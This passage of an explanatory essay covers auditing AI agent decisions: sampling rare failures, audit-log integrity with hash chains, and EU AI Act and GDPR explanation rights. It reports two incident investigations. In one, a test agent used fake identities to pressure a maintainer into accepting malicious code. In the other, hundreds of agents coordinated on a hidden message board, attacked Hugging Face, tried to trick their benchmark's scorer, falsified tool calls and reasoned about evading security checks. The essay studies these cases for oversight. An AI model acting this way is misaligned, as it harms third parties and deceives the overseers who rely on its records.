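Suppose a reviewer instead picks 300 runs at random from the whole archive, reads them carefully and finds no unapproved payments. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of finding nothing in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time is therefore:

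```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n
```

For 300 runs, this gives a limit of about 1%. In an archive of 10,000 runs, the shop could have up to about 100 unapproved payments even if the sample contained none. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the reviewer would have to read about 3,000 runs and find no unapproved payments.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every case. The limit rises from 1% to about 1.25% if the reviewer catches 80% of them, and to about 3% if the reviewer catches a third, as Muse Spark did with the poor summaries.

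The reviewer also has to draw the runs at random from a complete list. The 300 most recent runs might all come from one holiday weekend. If the monitoring software kept only some of the runs, the result would apply only to those. If 50 of the 300 came from one customer who kept reopening the same complaint, they would provide much less evidence than 50 independent runs.

### Random and targeted selection

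Random selection is an inefficient way to find rare cases. Suppose the agent made a payment above $200 in 200 of the 10,000 runs, and 80 of those runs (0.8% of the total) had no approval for the payment. A random sample of 300 runs would contain two or three of the 80 on average, and about one sample in eleven would contain none. If a reviewer instead used the log to select the runs with large payments and read 100 of them, they would find about 40 of the 80.

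Those 40 cases are useful for investigating the problem, because the shop can compare them, look for a common account note and rerun a few. But they don't show that 40% of refunds go wrong, because the reviewer chose runs where the problem was most likely.

The shop can combine the two approaches by sampling at random within groups. Say the reviewer reads 100 of the 200 runs with large payments and 200 of the other 9,800, and finds 40 cases in the first group and none in the second. Adding the groups together gives 40 in 300, or 13%, which is far too high. Weighting each group by its size gives the right estimate:

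```
(200/10,000) × 0.40 + (9,800/10,000) × 0 = 0.008, or 0.8%
```

The sample from the second group found no problems, but the rate there could still be as high as about 1.5%. Skipping that group would be a mistake, because targeted selection finds only the kinds of case that someone has thought to look for. For example, the reviewer would find a refund that the agent had split into two payments of $170 in the second group.

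### AISI's 122 runs

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

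Ten in 122 is about 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 14%. Because AISI reviewed all 122 runs, the interval describes uncertainty about what to expect from more runs of the same test, not about how many of these runs went wrong. It also assumes that the runs were independent. They were not, because one agent left messages and instructions for reusing its accounts on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. The real uncertainty is therefore probably wider than this interval.

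The 8% also combines models with very different rates. Mythos 5 produced 9 of the 10 runs in 43 attempts (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol produced the other one in 35 attempts (3%). The remaining five models produced none in 44 attempts combined. If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often and the others less, the overall rate would have been higher even if each model behaved the same.

We have even less reason to expect the same rate in ordinary use. AISI says the two models were not commercially available in the configurations it tested, and that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The task was also hard. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope, though some agents did so even with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet this way. A refund agent with one payment tool and a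 routine request has few of the same opportunities and much less reason to look for them.

These runs were also, in a sense, a targeted selection, because AISI examined them after its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. Evaluations reviewed because of an alarm tend to have a higher rate of trouble than evaluations in general. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A scanner with 99% specificity would produce about 400 false alarms for people to read across that many transcripts.

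In a search like this, the choice of question matters as much as the error rate. iTnews reports that the Mythos 5 agent reasoned that GitHub was probably real, but apparently still concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the model again in simulated copies of the evaluation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

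A scanner that looked for agents stating an intention to harm real people could miss all of these runs. A better scanner would also look for actions such as registering accounts, contacting strangers or submitting code to a public project. A complete record of the tool calls includes those actions regardless of what the agent wrote about them.

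## Whether the record is complete and true: the Hugging Face investigation

So far we have assumed that the refund transcript is complete and accurate. Real records can have gaps, and people or agents can falsify them. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked another company. Outside investigators had to explain the attack from incomplete transcripts that many of the agents had tried to tamper with.

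### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict:

| Condition | What the auditor asks | How the refund record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | The log lists a payment but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier request that a gate rejected |
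| Policy checkability | Did the agent comply with the rules? | The log has no field for staff approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log names the payment tool but not the agent that called it |
| Evidence integrity | Can I trust the record? | Anyone with access to the database can change an entry unnoticed |

They measure the first condition in two ways, because a log can include every action and still be nearly useless. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the share of the necessary details that the log records for those actions. If an auditor needs five details about each payment, and the shop logs every payment but records only two of those details, the time and the name of the tool, then coverage is 100% and fidelity is 40%.

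Checking a log against a policy can show that the agent complied, show that it violated the policy, or leave the question unsettled. Nian and colleagues prove that if the policy depends on a detail the log never records, the question always remains unsettled, however many other events the log contains. For example, if the shop's log doesn't record staff approvals, the shop can't tell from it whether staff approved the $340 refund.

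None of the five conditions concerns the agent's reason for acting. Nian and colleagues argue that an audit needs all five. This is plausible because each can fail while the others hold. But they have not yet done a complete audit of a deployed system, and they acknowledge that their evidence comes from their own tools.

### What a chain of hashes can reveal

Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection for a log. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry without detection. The second prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries, the third links the entries with hashes, and the fourth adds digital signatures.

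A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

```
fingerprint(i) = H( fingerprint(i − 1), entry(i) )
```

To see how this works, we can use a toy version of H. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the number in the new entry, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint. Suppose the refund log has three entries, and someone later changes the approval from "no" (0) to "yes" (1):

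| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Amount requested: 340 | 49 | 49 |
| Staff approval: 0, later changed to 1 | 52 | 53 |
| Amount paid: 340 | 25 | 32 |

An auditor who saved the last fingerprint, 25, can recalculate the chain, get 32 and know that somebody changed the log. In this toy version, somebody could easily make a change that the auditor would miss, because many different entries leave the same remainder. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, finding a second entry with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

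The auditor needs the saved copy because someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. For further protection, the logging program can also sign the fingerprints with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. This works as long as the person or agent trying to alter the log can't get the secret key.

Suppose that nobody edits the log, but the refund agent falsely claims that staff approved the payment, and the software writes "yes" because the agent said so. The fingerprints are 49, 53 and 32 from the start, and every later check succeeds. The chain protects an entry once the software has written it, but it can't show that the entry was true or reveal an event that the software never recorded. The shop would do better to take the approval from the system that staff use, so that the agent can't supply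 it.

The shop also has to set up this protection in advance. Nian and colleagues point out that signing a log after an incident cannot certify that nobody changed it before the signing. The added delay can be small. In their test, a tool that checked each call and wrote signed, chained records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

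### The attack and the material

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

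Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days in July and August. They had a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files from the week of July 7 to 13, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so reading just the first million of each transcript would take one person more than 30 working years. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents used about $400,000 of model time (roughly $300 per transcript), which OpenAI provided for free.

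### How much of the activity the transcripts covered

At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the board, excluding files, and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced three of those. OpenAI searched in more detail and traced six. It then repeated this with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of them.

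The first set therefore contained only a minority of the relevant activity. METR had asked for broader data in early August, but OpenAI initially preferred to publish and acknowledge the gaps because collecting the data would take substantial time. After OpenAI's own check gave a similar result, it invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. These came from a much simpler search, which selected every ExploitGym transcript from that week that contained the board's address, whether or not the agent had done anything that looked like an intrusion.

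The investigators then drew another 100 messages and had an AI agent search the larger set for their authors:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action | 1 |
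| Found an agent that had probably written a script that sent the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, so one of the counts must be wrong, but this makes little difference. METR concludes that the agents in its set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. Both are reasonable best estimates, but the sample alone doesn't quite justify "well over 95%". The 95% interval is about 95% to nearly 100% for 99 successes out of 100, and about 86% to 97% for 93.

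The resets were a fault in the agents' computing environment that erased recent activity from both the transcript and the agent's memory. The two messages lost this way came from the same agent, which later mentioned in its reasoning that it saw messages it had written but did not remember sending. METR used a separate method to estimate that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. This estimate is consistent with the message search.

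The search measures coverage of messages on one board. An agent that read the board and attacked Hugging Face without posting would not appear in the sample, although its transcript could still be in the set because it mentioned the address. Agents also communicated in other places. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that went through the package store. METR found nothing to contradict this estimate but did not check it carefully.

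Tracing the messages also helped establish who was responsible for what. The agents chose their own names on the board, and any agent could post under any name. At first the investigators were not sure that each name belonged to a single agent, but the larger set of transcripts showed that it usually did. The agents could not be sure who was posting under a name either. On July 13, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages, and by the end of the day 19 agents had posted 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that the sender held a certain key, but not that the message was true.

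### Whether the agents had altered the record

Agents had deliberately falsified some tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, describes all the cases they found as tests that were easy to notice. METR cannot rule out more careful falsification, which would be harder to find. It argues that if agents had managed to erase all evidence of tampering, the investigators should also have found some attempts of intermediate skill, and they found none. The argument is sensible, but it assumes that an AI reader would have recognised those attempts.

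These entries were already false when the software wrote them, so a hash chain would have preserved them unchanged. To detect them, an investigator would need a second record from a part of the system the agents couldn't reach.

A hash chain could have helped more with the message board. By July 19, agents had administrator access to the computers that hosted the board, and OpenAI copied it on July 20. METR saw agents try to delete or edit messages during the week it studied, and none succeeded, but it had no transcripts from after July 13, when agents had more access. If OpenAI had saved hashes of the messages somewhere else as they arrived, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had changed the messages since.

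Some earlier evidence had already been lost. Agents had been leaving one another messages in the package store since at least June 26. The traffic caused an outage on July 4, and two days later OpenAI switched to a new copy of the store. According to OpenAI, this erased all the messages on the old one. The switch was an understandable response to a security problem, but it left METR unable to read those messages. At METR's request, OpenAI shared one transcript from before the switch, produced by the first agent believed to have gained administrator access to the store. OpenAI also assured the investigators that they had missed no critical steps in that period, but one transcript was not enough to check this.

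### Rebuilding the order of events

To show that one agent's message led another to join the attack, an investigator first has to show that the message came earlier. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for places where an agent had learned the time from its surroundings, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between:

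```
time = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (messages since t₁) / (messages between t₁ and t₂)
```

If an agent saw the time at 14:00 and again at 14:20, with 40 messages in between, the method would estimate that the tenth message came at 14:05. It assumes every message took equally long, so one slow command can shift the estimated times of the messages around it.

To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. This test is easier than estimating times that are actually missing, because known times tend to occur close together and the hard cases are the long stretches without any. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates matched to within a few minutes.

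Errors of this size hardly matter for a chart of hourly activity, but they matter more for deciding which of two agents had an idea first. METR marks several of its charts as possibly containing small timing errors.

### Why the agents attacked

METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers to their tasks, as one might first assume.

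The order of events is the best evidence for this. Within hours of the first message on July 8, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, but the attack did not begin in earnest until July 11, about two days after they had the answers. The agents had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded from it that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

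The agents' actions suggest that they really believed in the check. They warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flags, because they thought that seeing one would disqualify an agent. Some also put their own tasks at risk in experiments to learn how the scorer ran. The agents gave something up by acting this way, which makes their actions better evidence than a sentence in the reasoning. An investigator needs both OpenAI's configuration, which establishes that no check existed, and the transcripts, which alone show that the agents thought one did.

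This evidence explains the effort to trick the scorer better than it explains the attack itself. For the attack, METR had AI readers examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and label every reason they gave:

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or transcripts from private datasets | 89 |
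| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The average agent had between three and four of these reasons. When the readers had to choose a main reason for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR warns that it did not have time to inspect the labels carefully and that these two reasons were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want another agent's transcript to copy the solution or to find out how the scorer had judged it. The agents were probably interested mostly in the scorer, but the data do not support the claim that they had no interest in answers.

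The agents in this sample also joined after others had found a way in. The search for login details began on July 9, when the agent that had started the board found a restricted dataset of transcripts from a similar benchmark. The agent that made the largest breakthrough on July 11 wrote that it might find earlier agents' hidden logs for its exact task, and that it had enough budget left to help others. Both cases fit either explanation. METR adds that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful.

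### A motive that nobody could test

Apart from the order of events and the actions that had downsides for the agents, the only evidence for this motive is the reasons the agents stated. An investigator could test it by restoring agents to the moment when they learned of the attack, telling some of them that the scorer checks only the flag, and counting how many in each group still join. If the agents attacked because they feared a transcript check, far fewer should join in the group told that there isn't one.

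The investigators could not do this for about 95% of the agents, because they had no access to the internal model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either, because the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model after the incident. That may have been a reasonable precaution, but it ruled out the most informative experiment. The investigators had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model ran only about 5% of the agents and may have acted for different reasons. Any rerun would also have to recreate a message board with hundreds of other agents posting on it.

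The timing of the attack gives some evidence about its causes without a rerun. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share then climbed rapidly to more than 90%. The discovery and the posts about it very probably caused the surge, but the timing doesn't show whether the agents wanted the scorer's code, wanted answers or were following the crowd. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope, then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

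Training might offer a different explanation for why the agents accepted assignments so readily. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave the effects of training out of the investigation, so METR did not follow this up.

### Errors by the AI readers

The AI agents that read the transcripts ran mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only partly check. One agent left a lot of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

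The readers also missed evidence. An early search for deception did not pick up the falsified tool calls, which the investigators found only after receiving the larger set of transcripts. A later search found 96 cases but missed one by the agent that had started the message board, so METR expects the true number to be somewhat higher. There were also false positives. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, but only three to six were real, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

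Some results depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. METR reports that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%. Both figures could be right, since they measure different things.

More worryingly, the AI readers tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen login details to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The AI reader that wrote this up did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated how serious the behaviour was, because the other agents on the board had approved it.

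The second reader was not an independent check. If several copies of a model share a bias, adding more copies will make the conclusion seem more certain without making it more accurate. METR therefore warns that its examples may portray the agents' reasoning too charitably or make their coordination look more impressive than it was.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR did not notice it lying in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have detected a lie. METR also says that reading about agents that cooperated against their instructions could have made GPT-5.6 Sol more likely to do the same. There is no evidence that this happened, and the errors METR describes look more like carelessness than a cover-up. Still, the method is poorly suited to investigating a model whose honesty is in doubt, because it works only if the model doing the analysis is honest.

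An investigation could reduce this risk by having another developer's model repeat the most important searches. It could also plant transcripts with known falsifications and count how many the AI reader finds, although planted cases may be easier to detect than real ones. METR believes a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. It also says that a similar investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI readers.

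### OpenAI's account

OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not set out to confirm its claims. OpenAI drew on METR's findings when writing it, so the two reports are not independent sources where they agree.

METR's report mentions several statements by OpenAI, and most of them fit the transcripts. METR found that agents often reasoned about avoiding automated security checks but only rarely about hiding from people, and OpenAI's researchers had the same impression. OpenAI's own search for severe deception had found nothing notable by then but was still under way. Hugging Face's account is a better check because the company kept its own records. It reports that it cut off the agents' access on July 13, and the transcripts show agents losing access at that time.

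The biggest difference is the period covered. At the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after July 13. Almost everything METR read came from July 7 to 13, so its report can explain that week fairly well, but not how the behaviour began.

### Who controlled the investigation

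OpenAI set the dates and agreed with METR on seven questions about the models and their instructions, actions and reasoning. OpenAI suggested one of them, whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

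OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private report to the company had included more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in this one, so METR paraphrased the others. METR also made some changes to emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the drafts.

Critics objected that a report is not independent if the company under investigation can edit it and can refuse access next time. They also criticised the narrow range of dates and questions, the lack of access to the main model, and the use of an implicated model to read the record. Some argued that companies should have to submit to outside investigation after a serious incident, as airlines do after a crash.

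METR had acknowledged much of this in the report. It took no payment apart from the free model time, and it says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. It also admits that the investigators worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, which affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and argue that such early access is very valuable. In their favour, OpenAI invited them back twice, and the extra data filled the largest gap in the record.

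The critics are right that the investigation was not independent in the way an accident investigation usually is, but this weakens some findings more than others. It would be difficult to edit a report to show falsely that 1,200 agents had used a message board, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to want that. OpenAI's control matters more for how serious the behaviour appears, because that depends on which examples the investigators chose, how they described them and which questions they could ask. METR's report quotes many of the agents' messages, but readers outside OpenAI can see the exact wording of the agents' reasoning in at most thirty places.

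## What each kind of explanation lets an overseer do

METR could show that about 1,200 agents had shared a message board, but it could not test why most of them attacked. How much such a gap matters depends on what an overseer needs the explanation for. The overseer may have to stop an action, repair a fault, assign responsibility, answer someone affected by a decision, or judge whether a model is safe to deploy.

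For the $340 refund, each kind of evidence supports one statement, and a careless reader could take it to support a stronger one:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Rule log | No gate blocked the payment | The agent had a good reason to request it |
| Single transcript | The agent wrote about an exception before it paid | The exception was why it paid |
| Resampled runs | The agent pays more often after writing that sentence (80%) than without it (30%) | The sentence caused this payment |
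| Executed counterfactual | Deleting the note lowers the payment rate from 40% to 30% | Deleting the note would have prevented this payment |

### Matching the explanation to the task

To stop the payment, the shop needs a quick decision more than an explanation. A gate can reject the $340 payment regardless of why the agent requested it. Someone reading the agent's reasoning live might catch a plan that no rule anticipates. But the agent can pay without mentioning an exception, and a hurried reviewer might believe a false claim that staff had approved it. Resampling every sentence takes far too long. For choices that no rule covers, the harness could sample the decision five times and escalate unless all five samples are payments. An agent that pays 40% of the time would then pay about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), but this check wouldn't explain why it pays.

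An overseer who fixes a fault has to test the fix, which is often easier than testing what caused the fault. If the shop moves the $200 limit from the prompt into the payment tool, it can check the new code with a few requests, and it doesn't need to know whether the note mattered. If it rewords the instructions instead, it has to run the agent many times before and after the change, because even with the old instructions a single rerun would end in escalation 60% of the time. A shop that believed the agent's stated reason, that it was rewarding loyalty, might delete every priority note, and the agent would still pay 30% of the time.

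Responsibility usually falls on people, so the shop needs records of who put the limit in the prompt instead of the code and who approved the launch. The agent's apology doesn't help identify them. Reruns can help show what the shop could have known before the launch. If the agent makes an unapproved payment in 40% of runs, ten test requests would have had a 99.4% chance of producing at least one. If it does so in only one run out of 10,000, ten tests would almost certainly have found nothing, and it would be harder to blame the shop for missing the problem.

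A customer affected by a decision will want to know which facts about them counted and what would have changed the result. The rule-based agent's log shows both exactly. To find out for the language-model agent, the shop would have to change those facts and rerun the customer's case. If the shop instead passed on the reason in the transcript and that reason was unfaithful, the customer could spend months disputing something that had made no difference.

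To judge whether a model is safe to deploy, an overseer needs to know how often it misbehaves across many kinds of case. One transcript of blackmail proves that a model can do it in that situation, but a harmless transcript proves almost nothing. The rates also depend on the prompt and the tools, as the shutdown tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro showed. An overseer with a perfect explanation of one incident would therefore still lack most of the evidence needed. Gate logs are a useful supplement because they show how many forbidden actions the agent attempted, but they omit anything that no gate checks for.

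### The argument for leaving decisions to rules

These limits suggest an argument for keeping language models away from any decision that someone must answer for:

1. A decision is accountable only if someone can give a true causal explanation of it.
2. A log of rules gives a true causal explanation.
3. A transcript sampled from a language model does not.
4. Therefore, rules should make every decision that has to be accountable.

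The first premise fits some complaints well. If a customer says that the agent favours priority accounts, the shop has to find out whether the note influenced the decision, and a convincing false reason would hide the favouritism. But many questions of accountability don't depend on the cause. For example, the payment broke the policy because staff hadn't approved it, whatever led the agent to make it. Nian and colleagues' five conditions for an audit don't include the agent's reason.

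People also hold one another accountable without such explanations. If a member of staff had paid the $340, the manager would have had only that person's word for why. A defender of the premise could fairly reply that the manager can retrain or dismiss staff, and that the prospect of these consequences partly makes up for the missing explanation. But an overseer can rerun the agent from the same moment a thousand times and delete the note in half of the runs, which nobody can do with a member of staff. The premise is too strong as a general claim, though it holds for complaints about unfair influence.

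The second premise is true of the shop's rule-based agent if the log is intact and complete. A rule log explains which rule applied but not why the rule exists, as Clancey found with MYCIN's rule about tetracycline. Critics can object to the premise on this ground, but the best reply is that the reason for a rule is a fact about the people who wrote it, and the shop can record that reason or ask them. The premise is harder to defend when a model supplies the facts that the rules use, such as whether a product is dangerous, because that judgement may be the only step in dispute.

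The third premise is right about a single transcript, but an investigator can use the transcript to rerun the agent, and reruns provide causal evidence. Medical researchers used similar evidence to establish that smoking causes lung cancer, though they couldn't tell which smokers with cancer would otherwise have avoided it. A defender of rules could answer that a complaint is about one case. If a court asked whether the note more likely than not caused this particular payment, a shop that didn't know its sampler could only answer that the probability was between 25% and 100%.

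Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would also require that rules can make these decisions well. A rule can easily compare an amount with a limit, but it would struggle to work out whether a rambling complaint describes a dangerous product. A rule-based agent would escalate such a case to a member of staff, whose real reasons nobody can replay either. So the argument works best for decisions whose conditions people can state in advance. It is probably right about those, because a shop gains nothing by having a language model enforce a $200 limit.

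### A model that proposes and rules that decide

One compromise is to let the model propose actions and use fixed rules to allow or refuse each one, as the gates did in the airline tests. The shop can then explain every refusal exactly.

But a gate checks only what an agent tries to do. If the agent refuses a $150 refund to a customer without a priority note, it makes no payment request, so no gate runs and the rule log has no entry. This customer may suspect favouritism as much as anyone who asked for $340, and the shop must again rely on reading a transcript.

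The shop could close this gap with a rule in the other direction, such as paying any refund up to $200 if the customer has paid for the order. The model would then collect the facts and write the messages, and the rules would determine the outcome. If nobody can write such a rule, the shop could check the model's choices by regularly rerunning a sample of refused requests with the note added.

### What the EU AI Act requires

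The EU AI Act puts many of its duties on high-risk systems, including those for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. A shop's refund agent would almost certainly not count as high-risk. A system like the one Macar and colleagues studied, which chose whom to interview for a job, probably would if a company used it for real candidates.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and trace how it functions (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The article lists what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces: the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It doesn't mention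 prompts, reasoning or random seeds for an agent that screens job candidates.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This includes being able to interpret and override its output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations using the system, to assign competent people to oversee it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for intervening and a record of what happened. Such a record shows that a person approved an action, but not whether the explanation they saw was true.

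Deployers must also keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, and Article 19 puts a matching duty on providers. The text that activeMind.legal reproduces limits the deployer's duty to logs under its control and allows other laws, particularly on data protection, to change the period. A company that uses a hosted model may never have had the model's raw reasoning in readable form, so it might fully meet this duty and still lack the text an investigator most wants.

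None of these four articles applies yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them, along with most other duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Under Article 111, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

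According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the stated reason for the Annex III delay was that harmonised standards and the bodies that assess compliance were not ready. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that a company can follow to show that it complies. Without one for logging, designers have to interpret Article 12's general wording themselves. They can borrow from a draft such as OpenTelemetry's, but that one makes recording prompts and outputs optional.

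People disagree about how much a log should contain. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, and the paper proposes recording these interactions too. These records would clearly help an investigator. It is less certain that Article 12 already requires them, because it ties the events that must be logged to broad purposes and leaves most of the details open.

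### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the deployer must then explain clearly what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure, and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it.

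The date this right takes effect is unclear. Article 86 is not in the part of the Act that the EU postponed, and Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change. On that reading, the right already exists. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A deployer could therefore argue that nobody can use the right before then.

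The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. This older right may matter more in practice than Article 86 of the AI Act, which an opinion article from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expects to have limited effect beside it. Either right can help people seek a remedy. *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide for companies from Austria's Sozialministerium, notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

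### The Dun & Bradstreet case

In February 2025, the EU's highest court interpreted the GDPR right to an explanation of automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court had ruled that Dun & Bradstreet failed to explain the assessment properly. A second court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the EU court what a proper explanation would contain.

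The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary of the judgment, adds that it could be appropriate to state how far different data would have changed the result.

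A complete trace may not be enough either. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the Court also rejected a detailed description of every step because it was not concise and intelligible enough. A printout of 40 rules in the order they fired would be excellent evidence for an investigator, but it would probably not explain the decision well to a customer. The company would have to pick out the rule and the facts that mattered and explain them in plain language.

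The word "actually" creates a different problem for language-model agents. Mondaq reports that the result Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer may not have matched the profile it used, and that the Court required the company to explain any such discrepancy. By the same logic, a company that passes on an agent's stated reason without testing it risks describing a procedure it never applied. This is an inference from the judgment, which concerned a credit score, not a language model.

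### Whether a rate would be enough

Suppose another customer, with no priority note, asks for a $340 refund, and the agent escalates the request to a member of staff. She asks whether she would have received the money with a note. The GDPR right may not cover her, because it is doubtful that escalating a refund request counts as a significant automated decision. But the same question would arise if the agent were deciding on a loan.

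The shop has rerun her case and can tell her the agent pays 30% of the time without a note and 40% with one. This is close to what the Court suggested, since it shows how much a change in her data changes the outcome. But she is asking about one decision, which has already gone against her.

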